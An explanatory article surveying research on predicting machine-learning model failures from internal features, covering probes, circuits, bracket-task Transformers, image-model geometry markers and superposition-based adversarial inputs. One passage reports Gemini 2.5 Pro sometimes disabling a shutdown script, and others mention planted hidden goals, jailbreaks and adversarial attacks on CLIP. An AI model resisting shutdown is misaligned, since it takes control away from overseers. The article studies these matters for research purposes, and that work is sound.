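# Empirical tests of predicting unseen model failures from internal features

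## What counts as predicting a failure from internal features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts these settings until the network gives the right outputs on a large collection of examples. The designers choose the procedure and the examples but not the rule that the network ends up following, and they usually cannot tell what that rule is from the finished settings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the rule from the computations between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour. If prediction works, someone who knows what happens inside a model could say where it will fail, or remove the cause, before anyone has seen the failure.

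### What a good test score leaves open

Developers normally judge a model on held-out data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training examples. A high score shows that the model has learned a rule that works on that kind of data, but often several different rules would. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates it with a method that trains several models to perform about equally well on familiar kinds of data but behave differently on unfamiliar kinds. A score on familiar kinds of data is therefore not a reliable way to choose a model that will work well on other kinds. A good score on unfamiliar data can also mislead, because the model may have achieved it by accident.

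In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case, a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession and was trained only on male professors and female nurses. A rule based only on gender would classify every training example correctly, and every held-out example too if the held-out professors were all men and the nurses all women. Gender here is a spurious cue, a signal that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

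More biographies of male professors and female nurses would be in-distribution inputs for this classifier. Female professors and male nurses are out-of-distribution (OOD), and we can state exactly how they differ from the training data. On a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, a purely gender-based rule would score 50% overall and 0% on female professors. Because an average can hide such failures, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst.

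A tester could discover the fault by trying a female professor. This is a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs, and it works if somebody thinks of the right input. White-box methods use the model's internals, so they might reveal the classifier's dependence on gender even to someone who has only examples of male professors and female nurses.

### Features, circuits and probes

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In a language model, each word or word fragment of the text has its own list at every layer. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that represents something a person can name. For example, Marks and colleagues found features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

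Single units in a network rarely have such a clear meaning, so researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, slightly expanded, an activation x becomes

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a feature's direction and stays the same for every input. Each f(x) is a weight, the strength of that feature on input x, and nearly all the weights are zero for any one input. For a woman's biography, a feature for female-associated words might have a large weight and a feature for chess a weight of zero. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. Training penalises the size of the error and the total size of the weights, which pushes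 the SAE to describe each activation accurately with few features. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as an activation has numbers.

In that study, the error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, and deleting it from the model's main internal channel severely disrupted the model. The model therefore depends on information that the named features leave out. If the cause of a failure lies there, a researcher who inspects only the named features will miss it.

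Naming a feature is also difficult, because labels that fit the training data equally well can predict different failures. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, where it has to pick a gender. In its training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the neuron that makes it choose the masculine article could stand for either "doctor" or "male". Only a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two, because a "doctor" neuron would cause a mistranslation and a "male" neuron would not. The professor-and-nurse problem therefore also applies to the researcher's description of the model. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case, in which researchers found a feature for refusing harmful requests on chat-style text, but it did not carry over when the same model processed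 ordinary web text.

A circuit is the set of internal parts and links between them that produces one behaviour. Marks and colleagues traced one in Pythia-70M, a small language model, for phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundaries of the inserted clause and carry the subject's number to its end, where a final group promotes the matching verb form.

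Researchers check whether the parts of a circuit matter by ablating them, which means setting them to zero or to their average value, and seeing what changes. On the agreement tasks, ablating a few of the circuit's features was enough to destroy the model's performance, while it took hundreds of individual neurons to do the same.

Some methods predict failures without looking for a mechanism. One such method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property or predict an outcome. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a mathematics or coding problem correctly, using the model's activations after it had processed the problem but before it began to answer.

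The usual score for such a predictor is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success. Suppose a probe assigns risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two right ones. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe averaged 0.84 across three sets of mathematics problems. AUROC measures only the ranking, so an operator can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at a given threshold.

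### Four claims that share a name

Lee and colleagues point out that "prediction" has two meanings in this field. In machine learning, it is any output of a model, such as a label or a score. In science, it is a statement, based on a hypothesis, about what should happen under specified conditions, and a different result counts against the hypothesis. A probe's risk score is always a prediction in the machine-learning sense, but it need not rest on any hypothesis about how the model works. Much of the confusion about interpretability and failure comes from this double meaning, so it helps to distinguish four claims.

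An advance forecast predicts a failure before the model has been run on the relevant inputs. For example, someone who had seen only a classifier's activations on its training data might predict that it will call female professors nurses. Lee and colleagues sketch a hypothetical case in translation, where nobody has yet thought of gender bias. A researcher notices that the directions for gender and profession are entangled inside the model, writes test sentences that separate the two, and then runs them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) regard this kind of prediction as harder than monitoring a model in use, but more desirable. With a correct forecast, a developer can act on a whole class of inputs before release.

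A run-time prediction is made after the input has arrived and the model has processed at least part of it. It uses the activations on that one input to predict that the output will be wrong or harmful. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes make this kind of prediction, although they do so before the model has written anything. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a probe on an early layer's activations on a corrupted prompt to estimate the risk that the model will not recover the right answer. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught between 16.4% and 33.4% of all failures, compared with 10% for random flagging. Between 57.6% and 76.6% of the flagged inputs did fail. This is useful for deciding where to spend extra checking, but at least 66.6% of the failures went unflagged, and the score gives no description of the inputs on which the model is weak.

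Researchers can also repair a model before the failure is seen, instead of issuing a warning. Marks and colleagues removed gender-related features from their classifier without using any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. Their choice of which features to remove was an implicit forecast. The evidence for that forecast is indirect, because accuracy on these groups can improve even if the researchers misnamed some of the features they removed.

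Diagnosis concerns a fault that the model already has. Experimenters often create a planted fault, an unwanted behaviour that they train into a model so that others can look for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), a statement of research strategy from a Google DeepMind team, recommends exercises in which one group gives a model a hidden goal and a second group, not told what it is, tries to find it. The team sees this as a direct test of whether people can understand what is going on inside a model. A successful diagnosis identifies the fault but may not show which inputs will trigger it. The searchers also usually know that there is something to find, which nobody knows about a newly trained model.

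### Four questions for an experiment

The same headline result can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the answers to these questions:

1. Did the researchers fix the prediction before they knew the outcome?
2. How did the test inputs differ from those on which they found the feature, and who chose the difference?
3. Did examples of the failure enter the fitting or the selection of the method?
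4. Did internal access beat the best method that does without it?

Timing matters because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will nearly always contain one that was active when a model failed and that has a plausible name. An explanation found that way has not been tested. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues predicted in advance that probes restricted to a few SAE features would generalise better to OOD data than ordinary probes, because they reasoned that an interpretable classifier ought to be more robust. This was mostly false, and they say they learned far more from such tests than from months of improving the SAEs' accuracy.

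The choice of test inputs can reveal part of what a method is supposed to predict. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether an item's price fell between two limits, then changed details that should not affect the answer. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, and adding typing errors lowered it to 80%. The researchers deliberately picked changes that caused a notable drop. This is sensible, since the study needed errors to predict, but it means they knew beforehand which changes lowered accuracy. The methods had to sort right answers from wrong ones within each changed set, but did not have to identify which changes would cause errors.

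A method that needs examples of failure is limited in what it can warn about. A probe for correctness learns from labelled right and wrong answers, which Lugoloobi and colleagues had to collect by running their smaller models 50 times on each question. Such a probe may extend to somewhat different errors, but nobody can train it for a kind of failure that has never occurred. Huang and colleagues distinguish methods by whether they need wrong answers. Their counterfactual simulation needs none, because it checks whether the model has computed the intermediate quantities that a correct solution requires. Choosing a layer can also use failures, though less obviously. Researchers who try every layer and keep the one that does best on the failures they later report have used those failures, even if they didn't train on them. Lugoloobi and colleagues chose among layers by cross-validation, testing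 each candidate on parts of the training data left out of the fitting.

Promising results most often shrink when they are compared with methods that don't use internal features. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with two simple predictors based only on the problem's text, one using its length and the other a weighted count of its words. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe scored 0.84, clearly better than length at 0.61 and the word count at 0.64. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, answering each question once, length scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. On coding problems with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the word count did slightly better than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

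It is also worth checking whether diagnosing a failure requires internal features. Nanda and colleagues did not need them to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They first read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused between its instructions to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied.

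### Whether the feature has to cause the failure

Researchers also disagree about what a feature must do to count as the basis of a prediction. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask for causal evidence. They use a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, and illustrate it with refusal, where a model declines harmful requests.

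Claims linking internal features to refusal fall into three levels. The lowest is that certain activations occur together with refusal. A probe can show this, but some other concept in an earlier layer may be causing both. At the second level, researchers change the activations and see whether the refusal rate moves. If it does, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tested, but not that it holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The highest level is a claim about a single case, that a particular internal change would have stopped a jailbreak that succeeded. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest a higher level than the evidence supported.

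Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to reach its answer can reliably indicate how it will behave, since a feature that merely correlates with correct answers on familiar data may stop doing so when the data change.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, reject that requirement. They want AI models to have something like the tolerances that engineers state for an instrument. For this purpose, an internal pattern only has to forecast behaviour on new inputs, even if ablation shows that it works against that behaviour, as it did in some of their own small models. They note that correlations between inherited traits are useful in genetics. Nanda and colleagues also do not insist on a mechanism and would judge by results on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task carries over only if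 the task rules out other internal explanations that would pass it but fail in use. They cite the poor performance of SAE probes under changed conditions as an example of what happens when those explanations are not ruled out.

Requiring a feature to cause the failure seems too strict if the goal is only to forecast failures. If researchers state a correlation in advance and confirm it on unfamiliar inputs, they have predicted something, whatever explains the correlation. But the correlation gives little indication of when it will stop holding, which a developer needs to know when users are about to do something new.

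## Small models trained on an ambiguous task

Li and colleagues tested their view on a task with two rules that a model might learn. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a string of up to 40 round brackets and answer true or false. Under the counting rule, the answer is true if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to close an earlier opening bracket.

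A string is true under the nesting rule if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far, reading from left to right. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. Its depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The third bracket has no opening bracket to match, so the string is false under the nesting rule.

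| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | true |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | true |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | true |
| )()( | −1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | false |

The training strings were all like those in the first two rows, where counting and nesting give the same answer. The 1,000 OOD strings were all like those in the last two, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting. A counting model labels all of them "true", and a nesting model labels all of them "false". Li and colleagues score the models by the nesting rule, so pure counting gets 0% and pure nesting gets 100%. The training data fit both rules, so a low score is a failure only if the developer intended the nesting rule.

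Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but accuracy on the OOD strings varied widely. Sixty-six models scored 0% and 28 scored 90% or more, though only three answered "false" every time. Changing only the random starting values, or only the order of the training data, could change a model's OOD score by more than 90 percentage points.

Eighteen models followed a rule that nobody had listed (the table's last column). They answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise. This rule gets half of the training strings whose correct answer is "false" wrong, and the models did not use it on familiar data. All 18 had a single layer and had trained without weight decay, a penalty that pushes a network's numerical settings towards zero. Li and colleagues suspect that the behaviour comes from a circuit left over from early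 in training, which the models had learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on others.

### A head that tracks the running depth

Li and colleagues looked at a model's attention heads to forecast which rule it would use. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that sets how much each earlier position in the text contributes to the current one, using weights that add up to one. The researchers read these weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

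A bracket is a violation if the depth just after it is below zero. A head tracks depth on a string if a single threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from the other brackets, whichever group has the higher weights. For example, if a head gives the four brackets of "())(" weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.10, with the remainder going to the markers at either end, a threshold of 0.3 separates the third bracket, the only violation, from the others, so the head tracks depth on this string. A head is hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

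To make the forecast, the researchers applied this test only to familiar strings. Any familiar string with a violation is false under both rules, so a counting model could reject it without locating the violation. A head that locates violations is therefore a reasonable sign that a model uses the nesting rule. No one-layer model had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to score above 50% on the OOD strings. Only 68% of the models that scored that high had such a head, so its absence is much weaker evidence of how a model will score. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a Transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, which would not produce a hierarchical head.

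Those percentages describe the same models in which Li and colleagues had found the pattern. In a revised version of the paper, they tested the head on held-out models and compared it with two other predictors. The first is a classifier trained on five general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, none of which measures depth. The second uses only hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling nesting models from the rest.

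| Predictor | AUROC, new models with familiar hyperparameters | AUROC, new combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models share their hyperparameters with models already tested, there is little reason to examine their internals. For example, one-layer models with weight decay always ended up counting, and a predictor can learn that without access to activations. When the combination of hyperparameters is new, as it would be for a developer trying a new training recipe, hyperparameters predict barely better than guessing, but attention patterns keep some of their predictive value.

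Attention also helps distinguish between models with the same hyperparameters. In every multilayer hyperparameter combination that produced scores both above and below 50%, the median score of models without a hierarchical head was at or below the 25th percentile of those with one.

The general statistics did slightly better than the head in both columns, so a human-readable description of the head did not make the forecast more accurate. The description's advantage is that a person can use it to guess what the model will do, whereas the classifier must first be trained on the results of running many other models on OOD strings.

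Both count as advance forecasts, since neither needs the new model's answers to OOD strings. But a tester who thought of "())(" could get good evidence about any one of these models by running it on a few strings like that. The forecast would be worth making on a task where nobody had thought of the string to test.

### The same test on English questions

The revised paper repeats the experiment with 79 larger Transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into yes/no questions. A model can learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the main clause's auxiliary. In the training sentences, these are the same word. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule moves "doesn't" and the second, hierarchical rule moves "does". All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. They differed essentially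 only in their random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data, so hyperparameters could not reveal which rule a model had learned.

This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that puts more than 0.2 of its attention weight on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. This test had a held-out AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general attention statistics. Across a wide range of alternative thresholds, models with the head followed the hierarchical rule more often than models without it.

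The head is less impressive as a yes-or-no forecast. Of the 79 models, 59 had the head. The precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) that Li and colleagues report imply that about 45 of those 59 followed the hierarchical rule, as did about 53 of all 79. Predicting "hierarchical" only for models with the head would have been right about 57 times, compared with about 53 times for predicting it for every model.

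The head's name may be part of the problem. In familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always also the first auxiliary, so a head that only finds the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Lee and colleagues raised this difficulty with their "doctor" neuron. It doesn't apply to the bracket head, because familiar strings do contain violations, and their position matters only to the nesting rule.

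### A head that predicts nesting and works against it

Most hierarchical heads in the bracket models were of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives higher weights to violations. A sign-matching head gives higher weights to violations if the string ends below zero, and to the other brackets if it doesn't. On "()))", which ends at −2, a sign-matching head gives higher weights to the last two brackets, which are both violations. On "())(", which ends at zero, it gives higher weights to every bracket except the third, which is the only violation.

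Li and colleagues ablated attention by making every head spread its weight equally over all earlier positions. Models with heads that detected violations on the OOD strings then followed the nesting rule less. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more, although both types of head had predicted nesting about equally well. Flattening every head at once could have removed some other important head, so the researchers also ablated heads one at a time. The effects were weaker but went in the same directions. Replacing each head's weights with its average pattern also gave the same result.

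It isn't clear why training produces a head that gets in the way. Sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to prune unused parts, so Li and colleagues doubt that these heads are leftovers from training. They suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The forecast used heads classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, while the ablation result is for heads classified by their behaviour on OOD strings, so the two don't cover quite the same heads. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% became violation detectors on the OOD strings, and 23% of all hierarchical heads no longer met the definition there. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to lower the nesting score for both types.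 The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still hinder it, but it does not show this for every head used in the forecast.

In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed the OOD score by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppressing head as proof that such cases exist, without suggesting that they are common.

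The ablations also cast doubt on the standard practice of testing causes by ablating on familiar data. Flattening all the attention in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average but changed many OOD scores substantially. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues think that backup circuits may compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

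### Symptom or cause

Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that a theory need only predict what people can observe. On this view, the suppressing head is a useful symptom, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without assuming that the rash causes the fever. They add that a full causal analysis was difficult even for models this small.

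Someone who wants causal evidence, as Joshi and colleagues do, would ask why the head and the rule occur together, since a different training recipe might produce one without the other. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on new hyperparameter combinations, which fits that worry, though 0.73 is still well above chance. Huang and colleagues found that features a model uses are better at predicting individual errors, which also supports the causal view.

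Not knowing the mechanism matters more for repairing a model than for forecasting its behavior. A developer who wanted more nesting might strengthen a sign-matching head because nesting models tend to have one, but this would probably reduce nesting. Ablating the head would reveal the mistake only if the developer tested the model on strings where the rules give different answers.

### Markers of transfer in image models

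The instrumentalist approach is most developed for image classifiers. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compare it to doctors' use of cholesterol as a warning sign before anyone understood the biology behind it. Each of their markers is a single number computed from a network's activations on familiar images, without identifying any feature or tracing any circuit.

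The markers describe the activations just before the network's final classification step. Each image gives one point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and all the images of cats, say, form a cloud. Chou and colleagues ask how far they can compress the space before the clouds run together. They project the points onto randomly chosen spaces with fewer and fewer dimensions, and look for the smallest number at which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. This number, N, depends on the shape of the clouds:

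N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which images of one class vary, counting only variation that matters for telling classes apart. R is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Ψ, the utility, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed its clouds in ways that don't help separate them. If P = 2, D = 9, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, then N = 18/1.8 = 10. Halving D to 4.5 halves N to 5.

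A low effective dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it was a bad sign for classes the network had never seen. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each architecture and training algorithm, they tried four learning rates, four levels of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks scored above 99% on their training images and between 88% and 95% on held-out ones.

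For the OOD test, the researchers froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations, using images from other classes. Failure here means that the new classifier has low accuracy, so the network did not provide useful features for the new task. In most comparisons, the new images came from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives correlations with OOD accuracy for 16 combinations of architecture, training algorithm and test data. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 for effective dimension and from 0.62 to 0.94 for utility. For accuracy on held-out familiar images, they ranged from −0.96 to 0.76 and were negative in nine of the 16 combinations. In those nine, choosing the network with the best score on familiar images would tend to give one that transferred worse.

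Chou and colleagues also report that untrained networks have a high effective dimension but generalise badly, so the marker is only useful for comparing networks that have already learned their task. Its usefulness also depends on how the data changes. When they kept the same classes but corrupted the images, for instance with noise or fog, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

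### A harder test on public models

The researchers then applied the markers to 20 architectures in the public library of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. The library offers two trained versions of each, and the newer is always more accurate on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used as the familiar data here. The researchers predicted that whichever version had clearly higher dimension and utility would transfer better. They picked the older version for 14 architectures and the newer for one, and made no prediction for the other five. They tested the predictions on nine new tasks, including recognising flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

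Chou and colleagues report that the markers picked the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, while ImageNet accuracy picked it 37% of the time. The gap is less dramatic than it looks because there are only two versions to choose from, so always picking the version with lower ImageNet accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. In the markers' 126 comparisons, always choosing the older version would have been right 85 times, or 67%. The markers' seven extra successes all come from one architecture, a wide ResNet, for which they correctly favoured the newer version.

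Results also varied by type of network. The markers were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the convolutional networks, but in only 12 of 27 for three vision transformers, which process images with attention. They were right in just one of nine for the largest transformer. Chou and colleagues had developed the markers entirely on convolutional networks, so the lower accuracy on transformers looks like the drop Li and colleagues saw on new hyperparameters. With only three transformers, it could also be chance.

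Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, so this pair is not special. Chou and colleagues say they aimed to show that geometry carries useful information, not to find the single best marker. They suggest that a low dimension reflects reliance on a few shortcuts, such as grass in the background of cow photographs. The markers can't confirm this because they don't identify the features involved. A developer can use them to anticipate trouble with new classes, but not to work out which images to check.

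Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, try to get closer to the mechanism by extracting a circuit for each class and comparing circuits across visual styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average for different classes. If the circuits for "dog" and "horse" each have a similarity of 0.8 to their counterparts in another style and 0.3 to each other's counterparts, the score is 0.5. Across 48 image classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unseen style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a common measure of activation similarity.

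Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score will rank models correctly given enough sampled styles. But the proof assumes that models with better OOD accuracy have higher scores, which is what a sceptic would question. They support this assumption only with their experiments.

Measures of this kind have worked less well on language models. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark built from 100 versions of the language model BERT that differ only in their random seeds. The task is to use differences between the models' activations to predict how far each model's OOD accuracy falls below the best model's. No measure in the original benchmark correlated strongly with this gap.

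### Changing the representation to test the cause

Correlations like these don't establish whether good geometry causes good generalisation or merely accompanies it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this directly in a small artificial world where they knew the right geometry. They trained 278 Transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on statements about distances and other relations between 5,175 cities, without showing them the cities' coordinates. The models then learned a new task, computing the angle between two lines that join cities, from examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them.

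On examples that mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Their median score on familiar examples was 89%, which gave little sign of this weakness. The loss, or training error, at the end of the first stage also predicted this poorly. It correlated with later generalisation at −0.41, and only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. A probe on the activations before the new task predicted generalisation better, ranking seven of those 15 in its top tenth.

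Yang and Park next trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activations of a good one. After learning the angle task, these models scored 28% and 27% on mixed examples. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7%, even though their outputs became more like the good model's. This comparison provides the causal evidence that the image studies lack, and it shows that two models can give nearly the same outputs yet differ in what they learn from further training. But this method requires a good model to copy, and Yang and Park found theirs by running the OOD test.

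### From many models to one

With a population of models, researchers can test whether an internal pattern and an outcome occur together more often than chance would predict, and check the answer on models held back from the analysis. They can also measure how often the pattern is misleading, as it was for the third of nesting models that had no hierarchical head. They can't get those error rates from a single network, however closely they examine it.

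The developer of a large language model usually has one expensive training run and no set of near-copies with known failures. The developer could instead use a marker from smaller or older models and hope that the correlation carries over, but the results for vision transformers are a reason for caution. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study of language models in ordinary use, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcript.

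To predict a failure from even a reliable marker, researchers need to know which rule the marker indicates. Lee and colleagues hope that studying a model on familiar data will help researchers generate challenging test inputs. In the experiments here, the researchers chose the inputs first because they already knew how the possible rules differed. Nobody has a list of the rules that a large model might have learned about medicine or computer security, so nobody can say which rule a given internal pattern would indicate. The list was incomplete even for brackets. The head test would have correctly classified the 18 first-symbol models as "not nesting", but a developer who knew only of the nesting and counting rules would have wrongly concluded that these models counted.

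## Failing inputs derived from a known mechanism

Researchers who understand a mechanism can sometimes deduce from it which inputs should cause errors, and then run the model on those inputs to check. In the bracket experiments, by contrast, Li and colleagues had to think of strings like "())(" before they could forecast how a model would treat them.

The early examples come from image models. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) found that one neuron that pushed a scene classifier towards "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto", and other networks made the same mistake. Pasting an igloo into a corridor produced "clean room", but only in the network they had examined. They built these examples by hand, and an edit meant to produce "fire escape" was less reliable than the igloo.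 In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text. They proposed attacks with written words after discovering that CLIP reads text in images. The best-known case, in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, involves a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. The team made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron.

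### Interference between features that share dimensions

These examples depended on the quirks of individual neurons. A more general source of errors should exist in any network that stores many features. An activation with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network needs more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The cost is interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps with it. For two features A and B, whose directions have length one and meet at an angle θ,

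reading of A = strength of A + strength of B × cos θ

Suppose feature A is absent and feature B has a strength of 1. If their directions are 90 degrees apart, the reading of A is correctly 0, but at 60 degrees it is 0.5, as if A were half present. These false readings usually stay small because ordinary inputs activate few features at once, but an unusual combination of features can make them add up.

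Superposition could explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly to matter to a person but enough to make a network fail. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed the link in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Increasing superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so in the image classifier ResNet18 they could test only whether training against attacks reduces it. SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret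 as a sign of less superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence, and calculated from the weights which small change to an input would most favour a wrong class. They then used a standard search procedure to find successful attacks. These had an average cosine similarity to the calculated changes of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction. Random changes scored 0.

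The close match is less surprising than it looks because these networks are linear, so the search follows a slope given by nearly the same formula as the calculation. The results on transfer between networks are more informative. Attacks built for one network fooled another 5% of the time when the two networks arranged their features differently, and up to 98% of the time as the arrangements became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in attacks on larger image classifiers. They conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

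### Predicting which concepts will not combine

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; listed by ICML as *Lossy Superposition*) applies the same idea to ordinary questions. A question about the capital of Spain, asked in Spanish, requires the model to handle a fact and a language together. If the model represents the two along overlapping directions, it should be more likely to fail. In theory, a network can recover overlapping features perfectly as long as few are active and there is no noise, but Lu and colleagues argue that real networks recover them imperfectly.

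They estimate each concept's direction separately, so they can rank combinations before anyone has written the combined question. Their score is called compositional interference, or CI:

CI = max over i of (1/n) · Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here a₁ to aₙ are the directions that a combination involves. For each direction, the formula averages its overlap with all n directions, and CI is the highest of these averages. The sum includes each direction's overlap with itself, which is always 1, so for two concepts the formula becomes

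CI = (1 + |cos θ|) / 2

For two directions at 90 degrees, CI is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. At 60 degrees, it is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the forecast is that the second pair will fail more often. Three perpendicular directions would have a CI of 1/3, so scores are hard to compare between combinations of different sizes.

Lu and colleagues measure success with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that fail, and recall is the share of all failures that are flagged. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. The baseline is the overall failure rate, which is about what a random ranking would score.

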